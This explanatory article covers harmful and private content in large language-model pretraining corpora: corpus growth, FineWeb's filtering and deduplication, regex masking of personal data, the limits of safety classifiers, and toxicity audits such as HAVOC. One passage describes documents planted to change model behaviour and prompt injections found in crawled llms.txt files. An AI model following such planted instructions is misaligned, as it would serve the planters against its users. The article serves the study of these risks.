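# Harmful and private content in pretraining corpora of trillions of tokens

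## How training corpora grew from 2 trillion to 15 trillion tokens and more

A pretraining corpus is the text from which a large language model first learns. Most of it comes from the public web, and developers add computer code, scientific papers and, increasingly, text generated by other models. Some of this material is harmful or private. No one can read a corpus of this size, so researchers have had to find indirect ways to learn what it contains and whether the harmful or private material affects the models.

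Developers measure a corpus in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer splits text into these units from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "house" usually stays whole, while a rare surname is split into several pieces. In English a token averages about three quarters of a word, but the ratio depends on the vocabulary, so comparisons of token counts between models are approximate. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) reports that the average token in a sample of English text grew from 3.17 characters with Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, to 3.94 with Llama 3, released in 2024. If both models' corpora were entirely English, Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens would come to about 6.3 trillion characters and Llama 3's 15 trillion to about 59 trillion. The amount of text would have grown ninefold, while the number of tokens grew seven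 and a half times. *Motif 3* (2026), which describes a model with a focus on Korean, reports a corpus of 12.5 trillion tokens by the model's own tokenizer and estimates that any of the other tokenizers compared would give more than 15 trillion.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Training thus lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it. The formula has no term for truth, decency or privacy, so the model learns to predict a stranger's home address in the same way as a soup recipe.

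Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that by the end of this stage, a model has learned the structure of language and a great deal about the world, but does not yet follow instructions or behave like an assistant. It learns to do both in post-training, a later and much smaller stage in which developers also teach it to refuse harmful requests.

### Common Crawl

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages run by a non-profit of the same name. Gil Elbaz founded the non-profit in 2007 for researchers who could not afford to crawl the web themselves. Its software visits web pages and saves copies, and it publishes a new batch about once a month. The archive now exceeds 10 petabytes.

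According to Common Crawl's *September 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the crawl ran for two weeks and captured 2.17 billion pages. Only 587 million of them had addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. The rest, nearly three quarters of the total, were return visits to pages that may well have changed since.

More than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from Common Crawl's archive. Common Crawl also cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive. Developers made these versions by automatically removing duplicates, junk and some of the content they did not want.

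### Corpus sizes since 2020

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, 40% more than Meta had used for the first Llama. A year later Meta was using about 15 trillion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the two versions of its V4 model on 32 and 33 trillion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.8 trillion for the startup Reflection's first model, and NVIDIA (2026) reports over 20 trillion for a small model with 30 billion parameters. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list going back to 2010, which fills the gaps in the table below.

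| Model | Developer | Date | Training tokens (trillions) | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 0.3 to 0.4 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 1 | Meta | February 2023 | 1.0 to 1.4 | Touvron and colleagues |
| Llama 2 | Meta | July 2023 | 2.0 | Touvron and colleagues |
| Llama 3 | Meta | April to July 2024 | about 15 (15.6 for the largest) | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 | Epoch AI |
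| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 32 and 33 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | NVIDIA | August 2026 | over 20 | NVIDIA |
| Beam | Reflection | November 2026 | 23.8 | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

The older figures are uncertain. The usual number for GPT-3 is 0.3 trillion tokens, but Epoch AI lists 0.37 trillion "datapoints", a unit that seems to shift between tokens and words. For the smallest Llama 2 model, Epoch AI lists 1.5 trillion where Meta reports 2 trillion tokens, a difference that matches the ratio of words to tokens. Meta's own figures also differ, since its Llama 3 paper gives 1.8 trillion for the Llama 2 corpus.

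Epoch AI estimates that language datasets are growing 3.7-fold a year. The estimate is undated, but the list behind it ends in August 2025, and the models of 2026 fall well short of that rate. If it had held, the 15 trillion tokens of April 2024 would have become about 205 trillion by April 2026, when DeepSeek released V4 with 33 trillion. The published figures imply growth of a little more than twofold a year from GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V4, and they show none since Qwen3. One entry in Epoch AI's list, 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, would imply faster growth, but it is hard to reconcile with the 23 trillion given for the smaller model that OpenAI released the same day. Developers of the leading closed models seldom publish a count, so the largest corpora in use may be bigger than any in the table.

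### Why developers want more text

Models keep improving as they train on more text. Touvron and colleagues found that Llama 2's prediction error was still falling when training stopped at 2 trillion tokens. Meta then found that Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters were still improving at 15 trillion. Meta's announcement, quoted in the Interconnects newsletter's *Llama 3*, described this improvement as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the text brought roughly the same gain. The gain from each extra token therefore shrinks but does not disappear.

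The cost of running a model gives developers another reason to train on more text. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so C is about 3.8 × 10²⁵, the figure Meta reports. With C fixed, a developer can train a larger model or use more text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers worked out which split yields the best model, a result known as Chinchilla after their own model.

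Meta's largest model has about 39 tokens per parameter, which is near that optimum by the company's calculations. Its smallest has nearly 1,900. In a review that Willison (2024) summarised, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put this at 75 times the text that the Chinchilla result would suggest. Training a small model on this much text is an inefficient use of a training budget, but the developer pays for training once and for running the model every time someone uses it. Meta found that small models trained this way beat compute-optimal ones that cost the same to run. Demand for models that are cheap to run therefore increases the amount of text developers need.

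DeepSeek built a larger multilingual corpus for V4 to capture what its researchers call "long-tail knowledge" across cultures, meaning facts that few pages record. Obscure pages may also contain facts about private people that appear nowhere else.

### Unique tokens and training tokens

A bigger token count does not always mean more web pages. Unique tokens are the text in a corpus counted once; training tokens are the same text counted as often as the model sees it. Reflection published both for Beam:

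| Type of text | Unique tokens (trillions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web | 5.5 | 8.3 | 1.51 |
| Multilingual web | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.71 |
| Code | 3.6 | 8.4 | 2.32 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 2.7 | 5.7 | 2.11 |
| Other | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.77 |
| Total | 13.7 | 23.8 | 1.73 |

Training used 10.6 trillion more tokens of English web text, code and technical material than there were unique tokens in those categories. At least 45% of the whole run was therefore repeated data, while some of the multilingual text was not used. Reflection's engineers repeated data partly to fill the planned length of the run and partly to train the model again on the most valuable material. Meta had done something similar on a smaller scale for Llama 2, giving extra weight to the most factual sources.

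When text is repeated in training, a model trains more times on the leaked passwords that the filters missed, although repetition adds no new ones to the corpus. Beam's training repeated code the most, and programmers sometimes leave access keys in code by mistake.

Synthetic text, which models write for training other models, also adds to the count. VentureBeat reported that the American company Arcee used over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for its model Trinity Large, four times the entire corpus of Llama 2. Corpora also overlap. About 70% of the *Motif 3* corpus comes from Nemotron, a family of training datasets that NVIDIA publishes. Two corpora of 15 trillion tokens may share a large part of their pages, and a harmful page in a popular dataset can reach every model trained on that dataset.

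### Why nobody can read a corpus

At three quarters of a word per token, 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 45 billion minutes, or about 85,000 years nonstop, to read them all. Ten thousand people reading eight hours a day, with no days off, would need about 26 years.

A random sample of a corpus gives a fair idea of its common content but is nearly useless for finding rare content. One millionth of a 15-trillion-token corpus is 15 million tokens, which one person could read in 94 eight-hour days. If 100 documents in the corpus contained the recipe for a particular poison, a random sample of one document in a million would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including any of them. To study rare content, researchers need a search engine that covers the full text, or they have to infer what the corpus contains from what a trained model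 can be made to produce.

### Kinds of unwanted content

Toxic text promotes or enacts harm, as in a forum post that calls for attacks on a religious minority. A newspaper article that reports on the post is not toxic, even if it repeats the same words. Much of the difficulty in measuring toxicity comes from this overlap in wording.

Dangerous technical knowledge can appear in text that contains no offensive language. A laboratory protocol for making a virus spread more easily between mammals may appear in a respectable journal, among thousands of harmless papers with almost the same vocabulary.

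Personal data is information about an identifiable person, such as a tennis club's membership list with home addresses and mobile numbers. Often it was already public, but on a page that few people visited. Credentials are passwords, access keys and similar secrets that open an account or a system, such as the key to a company's cloud storage in code that an employee posted publicly. A company can cancel a leaked key in minutes if it notices the leak, but a home address stays sensitive for as long as the person lives there.

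Illegal images are a problem in image-text datasets, which pair images, or their web addresses, with captions. Developers use these datasets to train models that interpret or generate images. Meta trained the image encoder for Llama 3 on such pairs. The most serious examples are photographs of child sexual abuse that a crawler collected along with their captions. Possessing these photographs is a crime in most countries, so researchers cannot simply open the files and check.

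Planted documents are documents that someone places on the web or in a corpus to change how models behave. For example, a manufacturer might publish hundreds of pages of invented praise for its product in the hope that future models will recommend it. Web archives already contain something close to this. Common Crawl examined 584,107 files named llms.txt, which website owners write for AI systems to read, from its July 2026 crawl. A few contained prompt injections, which are pieces of text meant to make an AI system follow the writer's instructions. These presumably target models that visit the site rather than models in training, but the crawler archives the files anyway, and they can then pass into a corpus.

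Assessing each of these kinds of content requires knowing how much of it a corpus contains and how it affects a model trained on it. The amount alone is a poor guide to the harm, because millions of toxic posts may have little effect on a model after post-training, while an access key of a few dozen tokens does damage if a model repeats it once.

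## How filters turn a web crawl into a training corpus

Developers turn a crawl into a corpus with a pipeline, a series of programs that extract text from web pages, discard most of it and alter some of the rest. Few developers publish the whole pipeline, but Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, did so for its English corpus FineWeb. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) explain how they got 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots, the periodic batches that Common Crawl releases. To choose between versions of the text, they trained more than 70 small models and compared the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, none of which measures safety or privacy.

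To see what such a pipeline does to private text, suppose that in 2014 a woman in Ohio writes a blog post about her brother. She gives his full name, names the school where he teaches, and describes his bipolar disorder. At the end she adds his email address and mobile number so that friends can get in touch. The post stays online for ten years.

### Addresses, text extraction and language

FineWeb's first filter checks only whether a page's URL is on a blocklist of adult sites that a university in Toulouse maintains. This takes almost no compute and removes whole pornography sites at once, but it cannot find harmful text on a site that hosts all kinds of material. The post about the brother passes because it is on an ordinary blogging service, and a blog on the same service that calls for attacks on a minority would pass too.

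No later step in the pipeline targets harmful text, and Penedo and colleagues state in the corpus's documentation that a significant number of toxic documents remain. They took the blocklist step from RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) estimates that RefinedWeb contains toxic text at about the same rate as The Pile, a widely used collection from 2020.

The next program extracts the text from raw web pages, which consist largely of layout code, menus and scripts. Common Crawl offers a plain-text version, but Penedo and colleagues found too many menus left in it, so they ran an open-source extractor called trafilatura on the raw pages. It is meant to keep the main text and drop the rest, which may include a firm's contact details at the foot of the page. The sister's post is all main text, so the extractor keeps all of it.

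A small classifier then estimates the language, and FineWeb keeps a page if its score for English is at least 0.65. This step removes a call to violence in Polish, but only because of its language. Pages in two languages can get through. *Pretraining*, by Hewitt and Deas, shows students at Columbia University two FineWeb documents. In one, a blogger complains in Portuguese about Wikipedia's definition of particle physics and quotes the definition in English. A toxicity filter that works only in English could miss an insult in the Portuguese part of such a page.

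### Rules on form

FineWeb's remaining content filters are rules about the form of the text. One set, taken from DeepMind's MassiveText corpus, removes pages with too few words, too few common function words or too much repetition. After these rules, the blocklist and the language filter were applied, 36 trillion tokens remained.

A second set of filters comes from C4, a corpus that Google researchers built from a 2019 crawl. These filters remove lines about cookies and JavaScript, and they drop any document that is very short or contains a curly bracket, which usually indicates computer code. Penedo and colleagues left out C4's requirement that every line end in a punctuation mark, because it alone would have removed about 30% of the tokens.

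FineWeb also introduced a third set of filters. To find them, its developers computed over 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of the same 2013 snapshot, picked the ones that differed most, and tested 16 candidate rules by training models. The three rules they kept drop a document if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, these rules remove about 22% of the tokens.

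These rules ignore meaning, but they remove some private data. A membership directory or a dump of usernames and passwords is likely to fail because it consists of short lines without full stops. A program that contains an access key will usually fail because it also contains a curly bracket. This protection is accidental, and it does not cover code that developers add from other sources. The post about the brother passes every rule because it is written in ordinary paragraphs, and a manifesto or laboratory protocol in full sentences would pass too.

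### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

Many web pages are copies or near-copies of others. A news agency's story, for example, may run on hundreds of sites, each with its own headline and a few cuts. Checking every pair among a billion pages would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons, so developers find them with a shortcut called MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder described in 1997.

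The software cuts each page into overlapping runs of words, each five words long in FineWeb. The similarity s of two pages is the number of different runs they share, divided by the number of different runs that occur in either page. A hash function turns each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run, and the software stores only the smallest number for each page. Every run in either page is equally likely to have produced the smallest number overall. The two pages store the same number only if that run occurs in both, which happens with probability s.

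One such number says little, so FineWeb uses 112 hash functions in 14 groups of 8. It treats two pages as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one group. For b groups of r hashes, a given group agrees completely with probability sʳ and fails to with probability 1 − sʳ. All b groups fail with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ, so the chance of a match is:

P = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

RefinedWeb used the same method with 9,000 hashes, in 450 groups of 20. The formula gives these chances of a match:

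| Similarity of two pages | FineWeb (14 groups of 8) | RefinedWeb (450 groups of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | nearly 100% |

RefinedWeb's version separates duplicates from other pages more sharply, but Penedo and colleagues judged that the savings in computing and storage justified a less sharp separation.

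A few small edits can keep two nearly identical pages from matching. A page of 300 words has 296 five-word runs. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them and leaves the similarity s at about 0.97, so a match is almost certain. Changing ten words in different places alters 50 runs and lowers s to 246/346, or 0.71. The chance of a match is then about 60%, although 97% of the words are the same. Copies of a private profile on several people-search sites could easily differ that much.

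MinHash also compares only whole pages, so it misses a paragraph pasted into many otherwise different pages. To find such passages, developers have to search for exact repeated strings. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a such a search at the Chinese video company Bilibili, where only exact matching found a drop-down menu of month names that occurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl.

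### One snapshot at a time

FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each snapshot but not across snapshots. They had first tried removing them across all snapshots, starting with the newest and working backwards. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens, but a model trained on a sample of the result did little better than one trained on text that had not been deduplicated.

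To find out why, Penedo and colleagues took a snapshot from late 2013 and trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that had survived deduplication and another on text that had been removed. The removed text produced the better model. Good pages tend to stay online and appear in many snapshots, while pages that appear in only one included more advertisements and lists of keywords. Deduplicating each snapshot separately kept 20 trillion tokens and gave better models. The later rules on form cut this to 15 trillion.

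As a result, a page that stays online can enter the corpus again with every crawl that captures it. The post about the brother might be there dozens of times. Taking it down in 2024 would keep it out of later snapshots but would not remove it from earlier ones. Penedo and colleagues also tried keeping only one document per web address, which removed 71.5% of the 20 trillion tokens. By that measure, the average text was in the corpus about three and a half times, though some pages will have changed between crawls. Repetition matters for privacy because a model is more likely to memorize text that appears often in its training data.

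The experiments behind this choice could not have revealed much about memorization because they used samples of 350 billion tokens, less than 2% of the 20 trillion. A page with 96 copies would appear in such a sample 1.7 times on average, whereas training on the full corpus would include all 96. Penedo and colleagues show a similar effect in a simulation of 100 identical snapshots, where a sample of a billion tokens contains almost no duplicates. Comparing all snapshots is possible, since the Bilibili team ran MinHash over tens of billions of documents in a single pass. FineWeb's developers decided against it because of its effect on benchmark scores.

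### Masking personal data by pattern

In the last step, FineWeb's software searches for personal data with regular expressions and replaces any matches. A regular expression is a pattern that text can match, such as letters, digits and dots followed by an @ sign and a domain name for an email address. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) describes regular expressions as the common way to mask personal data in web corpora.

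FineWeb masks email addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, masks these and international bank account numbers. All three are easy to find because they have a fixed format. *Dolma* (2024), which documents a corpus of 3 trillion tokens, likewise masks only the kinds of personal data that software can detect reliably.

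A pattern that looks for an @ sign misses email addresses written as "anna at example dot org" to avoid spam, and a pattern for IP addresses also matches software versions such as 8.4.2.1. Phone numbers are harder to detect, because people write them with or without a country code and put spaces, brackets or hyphens in different places. A strict pattern for American numbers misses most foreign ones, while a loose pattern also matches order numbers and the ten-digit ISBNs of older books. FineWeb leaves phone numbers as they are.

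Filtering therefore removes the brother's email address from the post but leaves his mobile number, name, school and illness. No regular expression can find a diagnosis in a sentence such as "he started on lithium again in March", which has no fixed pattern and does not name the condition. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a multilingual model, acknowledges that some identifiable information may remain in its corpus after masking, and that someone could identify people by combining details. A language model could detect the diagnosis in the sentence about lithium, but it would also have to determine whether the patient was a private person, because a news report about a president's cancer has the same form.

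### Why a quality filter is not a safety filter

FineWeb's developers began counting tokens only after the first filters had run. For the losses from start to finish, a better source is DCLM, a project in which researchers from universities and companies compared ways of filtering web text. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, started with every page that Common Crawl had collected before 2023, a pool of 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. They then applied RefinedWeb's filters, removed duplicates and ranked the rest by quality:

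| Stage | Documents removed (share of the original pool) | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on language, address and form | 80.1% | 39.8 billion (19.9%) |
| Deduplication | 6.2% | 27.4 billion (13.7%) |
| Quality classifier | 12.3% | 2.8 billion (1.4%) |

The language filter alone removed about half of the pool. The address lists, the only step aimed at harmful content, accounted for less than a tenth. The final corpus had 3.8 trillion tokens.

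Discarding nearly 99% of the documents reduces the harmful share of the corpus only if the filter removes harmful pages at a higher rate than harmless ones. The effect depends heavily on which pages the quality classifier scores highly.

Li and colleagues trained DCLM's classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, taken from answers in a synthetic instruction dataset and popular posts in a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The other half were random web pages. The classifier scores a page by how much its words and word pairs resemble the good examples, and they kept the top 10% of pages. They chose these examples because language models trained on the filtered pages scored best. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 on their main set of tests, against 35.7 when Wikipedia articles were the good examples.

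A filter of this kind favours clear explanations, including clear explanations of how to culture a dangerous bacterium. It would probably drop a page of slurs, and perhaps the post about the brother.

FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, offers some evidence that this happens. Penedo and colleagues had a Llama 3 model rate 460,000 pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They trained a small classifier to predict the ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3, which came to 1.3 trillion tokens. They then compared models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Higher perplexity on a text suggests that the training corpus held less text like it.

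| Test text | Perplexity, model trained on FineWeb | Perplexity, model trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| "Incel" forums | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| "Red pill" forum | 33.9 | 42.9 |
| Academic papers | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Wikipedia articles on biology | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| Tweets in African American English | 247 | 575 |

The filter apparently reduced the kind of writing found on misogynist forums and increased the share of science. The added science is good for a model's knowledge, but dangerous technical knowledge looks like science too. The last row shows that the filter also removed text that resembles the everyday writing of Black Americans, although nothing about that writing is harmful. Perplexity on tweets by white Americans also rose, but less steeply, from 99 to 192.

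Text can also score high on both quality and toxicity. For *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) trained a separate classifier for each and ran both on more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl. Pages on sensitive subjects had the third-highest share of high-quality text of any topic, but the toxicity classifier flagged many of them. Most were news articles, which Parmar and colleagues take to be well-written reports on subjects such as wars and protests. A toxicity filter would remove many of these reports even though a quality filter would favour them.

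DCLM's documentation nevertheless uses low quality as a proxy for some kinds of harm. Li and colleagues note that people may have uploaded medical information or private letters without consent, or while believing that a site was private. As precautions, they exclude some malicious sites and "filter such content as low quality", but a quality filter will miss private letters that are well written.

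### Keyword lists, classifiers and large-model judges

Developers who want to remove harmful text have three main tools. The one that needs the least computation is a word list. C4's developers discarded every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities, a rule that FineWeb's developers did not adopt. A program can check a trillion tokens this way on ordinary processors, but it can't take context into account. A list that includes "anthrax" flags a history of the 2001 letter attacks and a vet's advice to farmers, but misses a recipe that uses only the bacterium's Latin name.

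Small classifiers learn from labelled examples. The simplest widely used type, fastText, adds up weights for words and word pairs without analysing sentences. *Dolma* used two fastText classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual content, and deleted individual sentences that scored above a threshold. Both learned from a public set of toxic comments, so they may recognise insults better than a calmly argued case for ethnic cleansing. Larger classifiers use a neural network that takes word order into account.

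The most capable and most expensive tool is a large language model that reads the document together with written instructions, as a human reviewer would. Such a judge can tell a report of a threat from a threat. Reading a whole corpus this way is rarely affordable, as the published figures show:

| Method | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | under 1,000 hours on a server with 80 processors, for 15 trillion tokens | *MiniCPM4* |
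| Small neural classifier | 6,000 GPU-hours for 15 trillion tokens | Penedo and colleagues |
| Classifier with 8 billion parameters | over 200,000 GPU-hours for one developer's whole corpus | *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* |
| Large-model judge | about $46 million for the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu | *LittleLearner* |

The first figure is from *MiniCPM4* (2025), a paper on small models for phones and laptops. The last is from *LittleLearner* (2026), which estimated the cost of labeling text by school grade from the price of Google's Gemini Flash. At the same rate, all of FineWeb would cost about $530 million to label.

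The usual compromise is to have a large model label a sample and then train a small classifier to imitate it, though the imitation is imperfect. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares classifiers with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, trained on the same labels to find useful factual pages. Their overall scores were similar, but they disagreed about which documents ranked highest, and the larger classifier's choices produced better models. Classifiers with similar overall accuracy can therefore differ greatly on the rare documents that matter most, and there is no obvious reason why harmful documents would be an exception.

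Another compromise is a cascade, in which a fast filter passes only suspicious documents to a slower one. The AliceAI developers kept about 95% of the relevant documents this way, with less than a tenth of the computation needed to run the large classifier on everything. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses a cascade to filter text about dangerous biology. A language model compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 papers, and documents with two or more of the terms went on to a neural classifier. The word list cleared about 92% of all documents, so the classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. However, dangerous documents with fewer than two of the terms never reach the classifier.

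In 2025, Anthropic tested several methods for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from fastText to large models given written rules. In one method, an ordinary model and a model specialised in harmful weapons text both predict the same document. If the specialised model predicts it much better, the document probably resembles the harmful material.

Developers must also decide how much to delete at a time. Most filters evaluate whole documents, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports better results from filtering individual tokens, and notes that tokens can differ in how much they influence a model's abilities. Deleting single sentences or tokens keeps the rest of the page, but the filter then has to find the exact passage.

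### Precision, recall and the base rate

A filter's recall is the share of harmful documents that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful. Because harmful documents are rare, a filter can have good recall and a low rate of false alarms but still have very low precision.

Take a corpus of 20 billion documents, of which 0.1% are harmful. The filter has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents:

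| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 million | 2 million | 20 million |
| Harmless | about 200 million | 19.78 billion | 19.98 billion |

Of the roughly 218 million documents that the filter removes, 18 million are harmful, a precision of about 8%. In general, with a harmful share h, recall R and false-alarm rate F:

precision = hR / (hR + (1 − h)F)

Raising precision to 50% at the same recall would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.09%. A second filter with the same error rates, run only on the flagged documents, would raise precision to 89% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. It would also let through another 1.8 million harmful documents that the first filter had caught. In practice the mistakes are seldom independent, since both filters are likely to wrongly flag a document such as a history of anthrax attacks.

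False alarms are concentrated in certain subjects, such as medicine, crime reporting and sex education. A filter that removes only 1% of the harmless text from trillions of tokens can therefore remove a much larger share of the harmless text on those subjects.

Some developers remove a fixed share of documents without estimating how many are harmful. *Apertus* deleted the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. If 0.1% of the documents in a language were harmful, only 2% of those deleted would be harmful, even with a perfect ranking. A strict threshold can remove nearly all unwanted documents, but it may also remove many suitable ones. *LittleLearner*, which sought a corpus with no knowledge beyond primary school, removed almost all the more advanced documents in its tests but kept only 35 to 42% of the suitable ones.

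In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built a safety classifier called SafeLM from 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, and used it to filter 600 billion tokens. The classifier rates documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) later ran it on a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens, which took 579 GPU-hours. It rated 77.4% of the documents at 0 and 1.0% at 5.

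Minder and colleagues then had a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, re-rate 975 of the level 5 documents. It confirmed about 26 of them (2.7%) as severe and rated 61% as benign. The benign ones included web address registration records, search-engine spam, source code and safety data sheets, which explain how to handle hazardous chemicals. The remaining 36% fell in between, so the classifier would do somewhat better if judged on detecting anything objectionable. It did not do well at the lower levels either, where Claude lowered the rating of 85% of level 3 documents and 98% of level 4 documents.

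These results imply that SafeLM wrongly rated just under 1% of all documents as severe, close to the false-alarm rate in the worked example. The results depend on Claude's judgements, which also contain errors. The false alarms did little damage for Minder and colleagues, who were adding short moral reflections to flagged documents, but a developer who deletes flagged documents would lose the safety data sheets.

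The audit covered only documents at level 3 or above, so it can't be used to estimate how many harmful documents SafeLM missed. Measuring that is harder because, in the worked example, only about one in 9,900 of the documents that pass the filter is harmful. An auditor would have to check a million of them to find 100. The computing is feasible, since a million documents would take about 260 GPU-hours at the speed Minder and colleagues report for a mid-sized model. But if the auditing model wrongly flagged even 0.1% of harmless documents, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms along with the 100 real cases, and people would have to read them all to find the real ones.

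## Estimates of harmful text from samples and full-text searches

The most direct way to estimate how much harmful text a corpus contains is to classify a random sample of it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) took one million English web pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify all three million.

### A million pages from each of three corpora

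The Microsoft researchers instructed GPT-4o to rate each page as safe, topical or toxic for each of five harms. A topical page discusses the harm without promoting it, as clinical guidelines on eating disorders do. A toxic page promotes the harm or helps people do it. One example is a page on a soundproofing website that gives advice on vomiting without being heard. A blocklist of harmful sites would probably not include that website.

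In the table below, ideological harm means misinformation, conspiracy theories and political radicalisation. The figures are percentages of pages, and a page can count under more than one harm.

| Harm | Common Crawl, toxic | C4, toxic | FineWeb, toxic | Common Crawl, topical | C4, topical | FineWeb, topical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
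| Ideological harm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Sexual content | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Illegal activities | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Any of the five | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.6 |

Two specialists labelled 491 pages by hand to check GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o found 79% of the pages they considered toxic (recall), and they agreed with 87% of its toxic ratings (precision). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.83. It was only 0.67 for hate and violence, because GPT-4o had trouble with news reports that quote hateful statements. For self-inflicted harm it was 0.69, and the specialists disagreed with 41% of the toxic ratings, but they considered only 12 pages in the test toxic in this category.

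If precision (P) and recall (R) were the same on the full sample, the true share of toxic pages would be the measured share times P / R, or about 4.5% for Common Crawl. But they may well differ. The 491 test pages came from about 50,000 that a broader prompt had picked out of a million, so toxic pages were much more common among them than on the web, which makes the measured precision higher than it would be on random pages. But the harmless pages in the test were unusually hard to classify, which lowers the measured precision.

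### Why FineWeb scores nearly as high as the raw crawl

A category's share of pages after filtering, divided by its share before, gives its survival rate relative to the average page. Toxic sexual pages survived FineWeb's filters at about 0.4 times the average rate, as one would expect from a blocklist of adult sites. Toxic pages on self-inflicted harm survived at about 1.8 times the average rate, and topical pages of all kinds at about 3 times.

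FineWeb's rules on form explain much of this. Mendu and colleagues ran a topic classifier on the three samples and found more shopping pages in Common Crawl and more pages on news, health and law in C4 and FineWeb. Shopping pages consist largely of short lines and repeated text, which the rules remove. Most of these pages are harmless, so removing them raises the share of everything else, including harmful pages. Extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts accounted for 91% of the toxic pages on self-inflicted harm, and the rules don't remove an article that recommends starvation if its paragraphs are well formed.

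Mendu and colleagues attribute the lower toxicity of both filtered corpora to keyword filters, but only C4's developers used a list of obscene words. That list probably explains why C4 has the least toxic sexual content of the three corpora. FineWeb's increase in self-inflicted harm is less certain than its decrease in sexual content, because GPT-4o's precision was lowest for self-inflicted harm.

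FineWeb's filters discard most of the pages in a crawl, so the number of toxic pages falls steeply even though their share hardly changes.

### The HAVOC test of model completions

Mendu and colleagues also created a test, HAVOC, of what models write when they continue text from the web. They took 10,376 passages from the sampled pages and split each at the point where a continuation seemed most likely to turn toxic. Six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families, none of them post-trained, then continued the openings for 200 tokens. GPT-4o, using the same instructions as before, rated 26.7% of the continuations toxic on average across the models.

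GPT-4o judged each opening together with the model's continuation. It rated about 10% of these combined texts toxic when the opening was safe and 76% when the opening was toxic. The second figure is hard to interpret because a text with a toxic opening could be rated toxic even if the model continued it harmlessly.

HAVOC shows that these models can produce toxic text, but not that toxic pages in their corpora are the cause. A model trained only on novels and news reports might also continue a threat with another threat, because that is the most probable next line. Testing whether toxic pages are the cause would require training two models on the same corpus, one with the toxic pages and one without. Mendu and colleagues leave this comparison to future work. The developers of the six models have not published their corpora, so outsiders cannot check how many toxic pages each model was trained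 on.

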